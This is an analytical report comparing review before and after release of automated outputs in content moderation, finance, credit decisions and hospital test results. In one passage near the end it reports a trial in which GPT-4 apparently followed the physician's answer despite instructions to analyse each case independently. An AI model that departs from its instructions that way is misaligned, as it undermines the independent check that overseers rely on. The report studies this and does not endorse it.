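In January 2025 Meta announced that its software would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. It would act on lesser violations only after somebody reported them. The change should reduce the number of innocent posts removed, but viewers should also see more bad posts before anyone intervenes.

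People who post do seem to have benefited. By August, Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). But a platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its software is no more accurate, so this figure is weak evidence of the quality of the remaining decisions.

The harm to viewers is harder to judge. Meta tracks prevalence, an estimate of how often people see posts that break its rules. In the third quarter of 2025 Meta reported that prevalence was steady in most areas but had risen for nudity and violent content on both platforms and for bullying on Facebook. It attributed the increases largely to new training for the reviewers who label the posts sampled for the estimate. That may be right, but bullying is also the sort of violation one would expect to spread if software stopped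 screening for it.

A low average error rate can hide short periods with many more errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. In Papadakis's terms, the process was out of control during that period, and a removal was much more likely to be wrong than the quarterly figure suggests.

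Meta is introducing newer AI in phases. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that one system found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If independent tests confirmed this, requiring human review before such removals would delay them and might even add errors.

### Suspended accounts

Losing an account is usually worse than losing a post, because the owner can lose contacts, photographs and sometimes an income. In the first half of 2025, Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU, 97% of them automatically. Most were probably fake, and their creators had little reason to complain. But Facebook received 3.8 million complaints about terminations and restored 861,537 accounts. People who complain cannot use Facebook while they wait for a decision. Meta cautions that not every restoration corrects a mistake,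 but even if only half of them did, Facebook wrongly terminated more than 400,000 EU accounts.

A user whose complaint fails can take the dispute to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspensions in June 2025, and they quickly became its most common type. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, over 5,000 of which fell within its remit. To review a suspension, the centre needs the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms rarely sent it, and some said they could not find it. The centre could therefore review fewer than 150 suspensions, and it overturned 35% of them.

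When a platform sends the centre nothing, the centre usually rules for the user by default. Its rulings are not binding, and a default ruling gives the platform no new reason to restore the account. Many users were frustrated that they had won a ruling without anyone outside the platform examining why it suspended them.

These defaults also make outside review look harsher on platforms than it is. By Maynard's count, 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platforms. At Appeals Centre Europe, 88% of decisions over its reporting year went against them, but only 59% did in cases where the centre had seen the content.

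In March 2026, Meta announced that its Oversight Board, an outside panel that hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, would for the first time review how the company disables accounts. This review could be more useful than individual appeals if the board can examine suspensions that nobody disputed.

### Notes that wait for approval

X, formerly Twitter, holds some AI-written text until people approve it. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Since 2025, AI systems have been able to write notes too, but X shows a note only after human raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

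The method that X published for this purpose treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates all these quantities from the ratings. Viewpoint and slant are positions on a scale that often resembles the political left and right. If people on one side rate a note highly and those on the other rate it poorly, the last term accounts for their ratings, and the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. If both sides rate it highly, slant cannot explain the ratings, so the estimate rises. X displays the note once that estimate passes a threshold.

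This is a form of review before release, though not a review gate in the strict sense, because no named person can approve or stop a note. It protects authors from having a false or partisan correction attached to their posts. The disadvantage for viewers is that the original post stays visible without a note while the raters decide. AI can write a note within seconds, but if the raters take a day to agree, most of the post's audience may have seen it without the note. On the most divisive subjects the raters may never agree, and then even an accurate note stays hidden.

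## Review before and after release in finance

Financial firms release some outputs immediately and hold others for approval, often within the same company. A US brokerage firm needs a supervisor's approval before it publishes most advertisements, but its staff can email a client without approval, and its computers send orders to the stock exchange far faster than a person could read them. Lenders let software refuse applicants outright. Each arrangement has a sound reason, but those reasons depend on features of finance that medicine mostly lacks.

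### Messages to clients

Brokerage firms that deal with the American public generally have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written messages to retail investors (anyone who does not count as an institution) by how many of them receive the message within any 30 calendar days. If more than 25 do, the message is a "retail communication", and a principal (a supervisor with the right registration) must approve it before the firm uses it. If 25 or fewer do, it is "correspondence", which the firm must supervise but need not read in advance.

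Some widely read messages are exempt from advance approval. They include posts in interactive online forums and texts that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm, such as commentary on the day's market. Firms supervise these messages the same way they supervise correspondence. Typically, software searches sent messages for risky phrases such as "guaranteed return", and a supervisor reads the flagged messages and a sample of the rest. FINRA's supervision rule requires a record of who reviewed a message and when, and merely opening the message does not count as a review.

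Basing the timing of review on audience size makes sense. A principal needs the same ten minutes to check an advertisement whether 30 people or 30,000 will read it, but the harm from a misleading claim grows with every reader. An email to one client can harm only that client, who may be waiting for an answer. But the cutoff of 25 is arbitrary, and one email that persuades a retired couple to put all their savings into a single risky bond may do more damage than a careless newsletter.

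AI makes it harder to distinguish correspondence from retail communications. In answers posted in May 2024, FINRA told firms that a chatbot's messages can be either, depending on their nature and on how many people receive them, and that firms are responsible for AI-written text as they are for text written by people. Suppose a chatbot describes a bond fund to one client and then gives 25 others essentially the same answer within a month. If those answers count as a single communication, a principal should have approved it before the first client saw it, when nobody could have known that 25 more would ask. If small differences in wording make them separate messages, the firm could send thousands without prior approval.

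The lighter rules for correspondence are also based on the assumption that a person wrote it. When an adviser emails a client, at least one person who knows the client has seen the message. The principal who approves an advertisement has checked it but has probably never met the reader. An AI message sent to a single client before anyone at the firm has read it has neither protection, yet it falls under the lighter rules.

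### The plan to end mandatory approval

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to let each firm decide which kinds of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The firm would consider factors such as the product's complexity, who prepared the message, whether it recommends an investment and whether similar messages have caused problems before. A firm that released some messages without advance review would have to train its staff, monitor what they send and keep evidence of both.

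One of FINRA's reasons is the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. The International Council for Derivative Trading's *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* agrees that the current rule suits firms that produce a countable number of messages, and cites the 172,898 retail communications that FINRA reviewed after their first use from 2023 to 2025. That number is weak evidence of high volume because, together with the 4,501 communications that firms filed before use, it averages about 100 a year per firm that filed anything, and half of those firms filed eight or fewer in three years. A count of the messages that firms don't have to file would be more relevant, but the notice doesn't give one.

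The filings are more useful as a check on the principals. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, and FINRA's staff then review it. The staff found that 10% of the communications filed after first use broke the rules, so roughly 17,300 that broke them reached the public after a named human reviewer had approved them. These figures aren't enough to calculate the share of bad drafts that principals catch, because FINRA never sees the drafts they reject. That share would be 50% if principals rejected as many bad drafts as they approved, and 90% if they rejected nine times as many.

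Communications filed before use did worse, with 24% breaking the rules, but about four fifths of the noncompliant filings came from firms in their first year. A firm must file its widely published material in advance during that year, and 889 of the 1,295 first-year filings (69%) were noncompliant.

This matters for another part of the proposal, on advertisements that compare investment funds using rankings the fund companies devised themselves. Firms must currently withhold these until FINRA has reviewed them, which took an average of 17 business days in 2025. FINRA would let firms publish first and file within 10 business days. It considers the risk small because only 13% of these advertisements were noncompliant, compared with 24% of everything filed before use. But beginners' mistakes inflate the 24%, and the 13% is slightly higher than the 10% for material that firms may already publish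 first. Reviews of published material took 15 business days on average, so a misleading ranking could stay in use for about five weeks before FINRA objected. However, FINRA found only 176 noncompliant advertisements of this kind in three years, so the change would affect few investors.

The old rule still applies for now. As of October 2026, FINRA planned to file its overhaul with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027. The SEC generally has up to 240 days to decide after it publishes a filing, so the old rule's approval requirement could last into early 2028. FINRA was also still gathering views for new guidance on AI. FINRA (2025) had already added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report. In the following year's report, it asked firms to tighten their AI controls, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

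The SEC has ended a requirement that a principal approve in advance certain changes to how a broker divides an investment adviser's bulk order among the adviser's clients. FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026) explains that the exception to this requirement now covers all such allocations, because approval has limited use in an automated environment.

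Advertisements are about to become harder to review. Almazora (2026) reports in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that the SEC has approved a change that will let brokers present targeted returns. FINRA (2026) requires such projections to have a sound basis. A reviewer can quickly see whether a disclaimer is missing, but has to examine the assumptions behind a projection to know whether it is reasonable. If firms are allowed to skip advance approval, projections would be a poor type of advertisement to start with.

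The main difference between finance and medicine here is whom a delay harms. If an advertisement appears three weeks late, most of the harm falls on the firm selling the product, and investors lose almost nothing. A patient waiting for a test result may be anxious or need it to start treatment. FINRA's rule is therefore a poor model for releasing test results, but it would suit an AI-written leaflet that a hospital plans to send to 5,000 people with diabetes.

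### Automatic limits on trading

An exchange can execute an order in a fraction of a second, so automated trading would be impossible if a person had to approve each order. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, instead requires brokers to put automatic limits between their trading software and the market. The limits must be designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit;
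- orders with a price or size outside set bounds;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

People review the limits, but no one reviews individual orders before release. The broker must check at least once a year that its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The limits replace human review of each order, much as the Beijing laboratory's rules replace a technologist's review of most blood tests.

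The rule is sensible because the mistakes it targets are easy to define in numbers and can multiply within seconds. Someone reviewing completed trades would notice a runaway program too late, as happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The fault was in its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It developed in four steps:

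1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.
3. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.
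4. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent order after order with no counter to stop it.

Within about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others short (without owning them). It lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight made over half of all the trades while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

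Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails warning of the error "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, meant for pre-market trading, had triggered them. Nobody acted on the emails before the market opened at 9:30 or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did would have had to realise that an error about a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier was urgent. No particular person had to respond, and trading would begin at 9:30 whether or not anyone did. Knight could have made the emails a review gate by keeping the router disconnected until someone had explained the error.

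Human monitoring after the market opened was no better. Senior employees saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not stop an order. Technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

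The unexplained trades were accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If Knight's $6.65 billion in unwanted positions had built up at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in about a second. An automatic stop at that point would have kept the loss small. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a comparison that would have exposed the fault quickly.

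Human review would have been most useful before the new code went live, because one person could have compared eight servers but no team could have approved 4 million trades. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

But employees had reviewed Knight's controls only superficially before the incident. They listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk had used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed only the weaknesses behind that loss. Its chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, and did not notice that it didn't say the controls complied. A firm that reviews its controls instead of every output can therefore end up approving the controls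 as superficially as it might have approved the outputs.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. One failure cannot show how well automatic limits work in general, because a limit that stops a faulty program within a second rarely makes the news.

Hospitals could use similar limits to pause software that suddenly behaves strangely, such as an AI tool that labels twice as many X-rays normal as it did the week before. Limits would help much less with ordinary medical errors. Knight's faulty orders were unusually numerous and accumulated in one firm's accounts, where a running total could reveal them. A wrong explanation of a scan can look just like a correct one, and the next error may reach a different patient a month later. Knight's own loss was also purely financial, while a patient who misses treatment may suffer harm that no payment can reverse.

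### Refused credit and the reasons for it

When someone applies for a credit card online, software may refuse the application within seconds. The applicant learns of the decision before any employee does, and perhaps no employee ever looks at it. US law requires an explanation for the refusal but does not generally require a human to review it, before or afterwards.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days to respond to a completed application. A lender that refuses must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or did not reach the required score is not enough.

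Many lenders add up points for different facts about the applicant. The regulation's official commentary describes a way to find the main reasons in such a system, which is to compare the refused applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 200:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 45 | 75 | 30 |
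| Card balances | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Income | 45 | 40 | None |
| Total | 155 | 205 | 50 |

The lender would name the payment record and the card balances first. Machine-learning models often combine facts in ways that can't be expressed as a sum of points. The lender then has to estimate how much each fact contributed, and two reasonable methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

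Accurate reasons for a credit refusal let applicants find errors that the lender could easily miss. If the refusal notice cites a late payment that never happened, the applicant can get a free copy of the credit report behind the decision, dispute the entry and apply again. A loan officer reading the same report would probably have believed the entry. This is the best argument for releasing credit refusals before a human reviews them, but it fails if the reasons are wrong, because the applicant will then look for the mistake in the wrong place.

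The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two statements on how the rule applied to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if its algorithm is too complex to explain. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not use a reason from the agency's sample form unless it accurately describes why they refused. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where they shopped would probably have to be more specific than "purchasing history".

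The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In the notice, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explained how lawyers could still use the withdrawn interpretations in court to help borrowers.

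How much the withdrawal matters depends on whether the circulars had added anything to the law. Covington's *CFPB circular on AI credit denials at odds with existing law* (2023) argued that the second one had, and that the agency had issued it without consulting the public. The criticism has some merit where the circular called for more detail than the sample form. But Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and its commentary requires those reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. A lender whose software refused someone because of their card balances still cannot tick "insufficient income", though it is now less certain how detailed a true reason must be.

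### A human on request

European law gives refused applicants a right to human intervention as well as an explanation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the decision. A lender that qualifies for an exception can therefore refuse an application before any human has reviewed it.

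The EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

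The judgment matters well beyond credit agencies, because an employee who almost always follows a score adds little to it. A bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs staff who depart from the score when the facts justify it. Proving that they do is harder, since a low rate of disagreement could mean the staff are careless or the scores are good.

In February 2025 the same court clarified what an applicant can learn about an automated credit check. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after such a check. The court decided that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software had used her data, though not necessarily to the algorithm. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Such an answer would often be more useful than a list of factors, because she would learn what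 to correct or improve.

The EU has also gone further for borrowers with a consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. It lets consumers request human intervention whenever their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. Borrowers therefore do not have to prove that software alone made the decision, which they could rarely do from outside the bank.

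By contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with looser rules, which have applied since February 2026. They generally permit significant automated decisions but keep tighter restrictions for sensitive data, such as health information. A lender must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a token signature should not be enough to avoid these safeguards.

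| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software alone refuse credit? | Yes | Only under an exception | Yes, with restrictions on sensitive data |
| What can the applicant learn? | The specific main reasons | How the software used their data | Information about the decision |
| Can the applicant have a human review it? | No general right | Yes, on request | Yes, on request |

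For an ordinary loan, the British and EU systems may look much the same to applicants, who can be refused automatically but can challenge the decision. The difference is larger for lenders, which in the EU must first show that an exception applies. The American system offers the least human review but requires the most specific reasons for a refusal. Combining human review with specific reasons would be better than either alone, because a reviewer can do little for an applicant who does not know what to dispute.

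Releasing loan refusals before a human reviews them is reasonable as long as applicants can try again quickly. Holding every refusal for a loan officer would delay applicants who could be approaching another lender, and it would not necessarily make the decisions fairer, since loan officers have prejudices too. The case is weaker for a mortgage, where a buyer may lose the house before anyone reconsiders. Review on request also misses everyone who does not ask for it, as with appeals against content removal.

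The comparison with medicine is limited because an ordering clinician is supposed to act for the patient, while a loan officer works for the company that refused the applicant. Lenders also get much less feedback about wrongful refusals than hospitals get about missed diagnoses. A patient with an overlooked fracture will probably come back in pain, but a lender rarely finds out whether someone it turned away would have repaid. It does see its mistaken approvals when borrowers default, so its software can get steadily better at avoiding bad loans while still refusing applicants who would have repaid.

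## When to review before release and when after

As with refused credit, the organisation that chooses the order of release and review usually does not pay for its own mistakes.

| Output | Who sees it first | Who reviews it, and when | Can an error be undone? | Who pays for an error | What delay costs, and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine blood result | Usually the patient | Sometimes a technologist before release, then the ordering clinician | Usually, with a repeat test | Patient | Worry and later treatment, for the patient |
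| Scan report drafted by AI | Radiologist | Radiologist, before release | Not if treatment comes too late | Patient | Worry and later treatment, for the patient |
| Instant AI explanation of a result | Patient | Nobody | Seldom, because the clinic cannot see it | Patient | A longer wait to understand the result, for the patient |
| Prescription renewal in Utah's phase one | Doctronic's physician | That physician, before the pharmacy gets it | Partly, if someone notices within a few doses | Patient | Possibly missed doses, for the patient |
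| Removed post | Author | The platform, mainly on appeal | Partly, since the post can return but its audience may not | Author | Harmful posts stay up, for viewers |
| Investment advertisement | Supervisor | Supervisor, before publication | Only if investors recover their money | Investors | Lost sales, for the firm |
| Refused credit | Applicant | Perhaps nobody in the US; staff on request in the EU and UK | Usually, by applying again | Applicant | A slower answer, for the applicant |
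| Order to buy shares | Exchange | Nobody, though automatic limits apply | Rarely | Mostly the broker | Missed trades, for the broker and its customers |

A brokerage firm that skipped review would save its own time but expose investors to errors, so regulators have a reason to require review before release. Investors would always choose review before release, because the firm spends the time on it. A platform has to weigh authors' interests against viewers'. Patients bear both the errors and the delays in their own test results and renewals, so they are well placed to choose whether review comes before or after release.

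Releasing first is also safer when the person affected can recognise a mistake. For example, someone who posted a holiday photograph can tell that it was wrongly deleted, whereas a patient cannot tell that a scan report omits a tumour.

### Three worked comparisons

Holding output for review is worthwhile if p × c × (1 − u) × H > D. As before, p is the chance of an error, c the chance that review catches it, u the share of harm that a later correction undoes, H the harm of an uncorrected error and D the harm caused by delay. The numbers below are invented to show how the answer changes. One unit of harm is the burden of waiting an extra day for a routine blood result.

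| Output | p | c | u | H | Saved by a hold | D | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine blood test | 0.5% | 5% | 50% | 500 | 0.06 | 1 | Release first |
| Report suggesting cancer, clinic that calls promptly | 30% | 90% | 10% | 100 | 24.3 | 6 | Hold |
| Report suggesting cancer, clinic that seldom calls | 30% | 20% | 10% | 100 | 5.4 | 13 | Release first |
| Blood thinner renewal, patient has a week of tablets | 2% | 50% | 50% | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5 | Hold |
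| Blood thinner renewal, patient has run out | 2% | 50% | 50% | 2,000 | 10 | 20 | Release first |

A one-day hold on the blood test result would be justified only if the reviewer noticed more than 80% of the errors. They notice one in 20, because the laboratory's rules have already stopped the odd-looking values and the remaining numbers look plausible. Holding the result so that a doctor could explain it would add little. If patients misread one result in ten, each misreading did 50 units of harm and a message that evening undid 90% of it, the remaining harm would average 0.5 units per result. A conversation that prevented half of the misreadings would save 0.25 of those units.

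The cancer report has no errors. Here p is the chance that a patient who reads it alone suffers serious distress or confusion that a doctor's call would have prevented, and c is the share of patients the clinic calls in time. Each day of waiting counts as 5 units of harm. Both clinics have a three-day hold that ends early if the doctor calls. The prompt clinic reaches 90% of patients within a day, so the average harm from waiting is 6 units. The other clinic reaches only 20% within a day, and the rest wait the full three days without a call. With these numbers, the hold does more good than harm if the clinic reaches more than about 41% of patients within a day.

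The choice of which reports to hold matters almost as much. Suppose the prompt clinic held every scan report and only one in ten suggested cancer. The benefit would fall to 2.4 units per report, but the harm from the wait would stay at 6, because patients with clear scans would worry just as much until they got their results.

Whether to review the renewal before release depends partly on how many tablets the patient has left. A patient with a week's supply loses almost nothing by waiting a day for a physician, but one who has run out of a blood thinner risks a stroke. An emergency supply from a pharmacist would let the second patient wait too. The choice also depends on the medicine. A few extra days on an unsuitable statin usually do little harm, so if H were 100 and a correction undid 90% of it, a hold would save only 0.1 units, and releasing first would be better even for a patient with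 tablets left. This difference between medicines supports Utah's decision to move each group of medicines separately.

### When the assumptions fail

The share of errors that reviewers catch varies over the day. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The experts abandoned a correct first estimate because of wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Hurrying made these errors larger but not more frequent. A hospital that only counted its reviewers' mistakes would therefore miss part of the harm from hurrying.

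How much a reviewer's tiredness matters depends on how far the benefit of holding output for review exceeds the harm from delay. If a tired physician caught 10% of unsuitable blood thinner renewals instead of 50%, the hold would prevent 2 units of harm instead of 10. Two units is still four times the harm from delay for a patient with tablets left. When delay does more harm, the same loss of attention can easily make it better to release first and review afterward.

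A short hold can also become a long one without anyone deciding to lengthen it. Suppose one reviewer can handle ten outputs an hour and the outputs arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time in hours from arrival to approval is 1 / (10 − arrivals per hour). With eight arrivals an hour, approval takes half an hour. With 9.5 it takes two hours. With 9.9, which is less than a quarter more work than eight, it takes ten hours, or 20 times as long.

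Patients at a British hospital that holds certain results for three weeks describe something similar. In *Access to Results*, Coxon, Malloy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 357 users of the hospital's portal, of whom 85% checked it while waiting for results. Some had waited much longer than three weeks and feared the hospital had lost their results, and a few said some results never appeared. In the survey, 94% wanted access before a clinician contacted them. But fewer than 2% of the portal's users replied, and the 22 patients who gave interviews raised more worries about distress and confusion.

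The third assumption is that reviewers work equally well after release. A correction that might take a few keystrokes before release can mean phoning a patient and admitting a mistake afterwards, so a busy reviewer may be tempted to let a doubtful case stand or leave it until tomorrow. If slower correction cut the share of harm undone in the blood thinner example from 50% to 20%, the hold would save 16 units instead of 10. A firm deadline for review after release would limit this loss.

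Release can also help the reviewer, because patients notice side effects and report mistakes. If their reports raised the catch rate after release from 50% to 70%, and a correction still undid half the harm, the saving from the hold would fall to 6 units. So it isn't safe to assume that review always works better before release.

### Designs between the extremes

The most direct compromise is to ask patients, when they have the test, how they want the result released. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital group, does this for genetic tests of inherited cancer risk. The counsellor must record the patient's choice of immediate release or release by a clinician, and the software has no default. *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release* (Bell, Pipito and colleagues, 2026) found that 113 of 153 patients (74%) had chosen immediate release. Only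 20 of those 113 would choose to see a future result without a provider's involvement. All 40 who had chosen to wait would involve a provider again.

These answers may not show widespread regret, because the second question offered more options than the first. Patients could ask for the result in the portal together with a message from their provider, and 44% of all the patients chose this. Bell and colleagues counted it as provider involvement, but many of these patients may have wanted an explanation alongside the result rather than a phone call before it. Also, only 11% of the people invited completed the survey. Patients understood their results about equally well whether they first saw them in the portal or heard them from a provider. Among those with a positive result, six of the 12 who first saw it in the portal felt a good or great deal of anxiety, compared with three of the 14 who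 heard from a provider. With such small groups, that difference could be due to chance.

A Dutch hospital lets patients choose how long to delay the online release of their test results. Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues (2023), in *Patients’ choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results*, examined the choices of 4,592 patients. For blood and urine tests, 77% chose the shortest delay, one day, and 20% chose a week. For scans and biopsies, the shortest delay was a week, and 95% chose that. Only 43 patients changed a setting in about six months. Most patients may have been content, but some interviewees had forgotten why they made a change, so it would be unwise to rely on patients to revisit a choice that no longer suits them.

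Asking patients whether they want to wait takes staff time, and patients have to predict how they will feel. Someone also has to review the results during the hold. At Fred Hutch, patients who choose to wait get their results after four days if nobody has reviewed them. Austin Regional Clinic's *Customize your test result release timing* offers a five-day hold and warns that the care team may not review the result in that time. The warning is honest, and it lets patients weigh the delay against a benefit they may not get.

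If held results are released automatically after a set time, a forgotten result still reaches the patient, but more results will go out unread in a busy week. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group, describes a more flexible arrangement in which results are released automatically 24 hours after they are final. A clinician who suspects that a result could harm the patient can defer it for up to ten days, after which it is released anyway. Telling patients the latest release date would help under any of these systems, because the studies in *Communicating blood test results in primary care* suggest that patients prefer a definite date to an open-ended wait.

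Some practices change only the hour or day of release. CAPC, an American organisation for palliative care, describes practices that release results in batches, for instance at 8 a.m., or only from Monday to Friday. A morning batch keeps alarming results from arriving at midnight, but makes most patients wait a few extra hours. If a practice also released results only on weekdays, a report finished at 5 p.m. on Friday would wait 63 hours, until 8 a.m. on Monday. That is nearly as long as Kentucky's hold, and the weekday rule would delay routine results too.

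Holding back only high-risk categories of results spares most patients the delay. Cleveland Clinic's *Navigating the Reality of Timely Access to Health Information* describes a five-day delay for all pathology and cytology (cell sample) results, and an optional delay for advanced scans, which clinicians can request when ordering the scan. The clinic drew on a 2017 survey of 8,030 portal users, who accepted online release for tests such as cholesterol but not for cancer. A standing delay for all pathology fits poorly with ONC's warnings about organisational policies, unless a state law requires the delay.

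Doctors tend to like the idea of releasing normal results at once and holding only the bad ones, but patients would soon learn that a delay means bad news. *Laboratory Results Release to Patients under the 21st Century Cures Act* cites a survey of 315 physicians in the United States and Australia who generally favoured sending normal results directly to patients but had substantial concerns about abnormal ones. If a clinic released every benign biopsy the same day, a patient who found nothing in the portal the next morning could guess that she had cancer, and she would have no report to read and nobody to ask. Holding all biopsies avoids this but makes people with benign results wait too.

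Hospitals that do not want to hold results could alert the clinician when an abnormal one is released. The patient would face no delay, but the clinician would have very little time to act before the patient read the result. Mayo's outpatients who opened a scan report within a day typically did so about an hour after release, when their doctor may have been seeing someone else. The hospital would also have to limit the alerts to results that need a call and name somebody to respond. Otherwise, staff might not act on them, as happened with Knight Capital's 97 emails.

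Automatic limits followed by human review suit share trading and blood tests, where many faults produce unusual numbers. They are weaker for prescription renewals, because no rule can detect a hospital stay that the patient never mentions. Before adopting this design, an operator should list the errors that no rule can detect, and keep human review before release wherever those errors are both common and hard to undo.

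When a human reviews AI output before release, they can record their own view before or after seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this choice, in which 70 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases with a customised GPT-4. Physicians without AI scored 75% on average. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

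This is evidence against making every reviewer commit to a view first, but it mostly concerns cases where the AI was right. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so physicians gained by following it, and the researchers planted no errors for them to catch. A reviewer whose job is to stop the AI's mistakes may still do better by answering first. Everett and colleagues also saw signs in the transcripts that the AI was following the physician, although they had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should hide the human's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

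### Facts and values in the dispute over holds

Supporters of a hold want to protect patients from avoidable distress and error, while opponents think it puts the institution's convenience above a person's right to know. They disagree partly about facts. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis S.B. 922* argues that learning of cancer through a portal can increase stress and confusion, and that some misunderstandings would not have happened if a physician had delivered the news. In a survey of 82 oncologists cited by *Laboratory Results Release to Patients under the 21st Century Cures Act*, 87% said that patients' online access to abnormal scan or pathology results before a consultation has negative consequences. But oncologists hear from the patients who panic and have less reason to hear from those who read the report calmly, so this figure reflects what doctors see more than how often harm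 occurs.

Ross and colleagues distinguish the distress of serious news, which no schedule can prevent, from the anxiety of not knowing what a phrase means or when somebody will call. A hold only postpones the first kind, but a call during the hold can reduce the second. They suggest measuring patients' anxiety while they wait, the time from release to contact with a clinician, and the number of messages patients send. A hospital that collected these figures with and without a hold would settle much of the argument in its own case.

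Whether clinics hold reports for their own convenience is also partly a question of fact. A clinic that uses the hold to phone nearly every patient is doing extra work for them, while one that rarely phones has only postponed their questions. The Texas law treats both clinics alike, and it exempts people who fail to comply from liability and professional discipline. A Texas hospital that releases a report too early therefore faces no penalty under the state law, while one that holds it too long could face a federal penalty.

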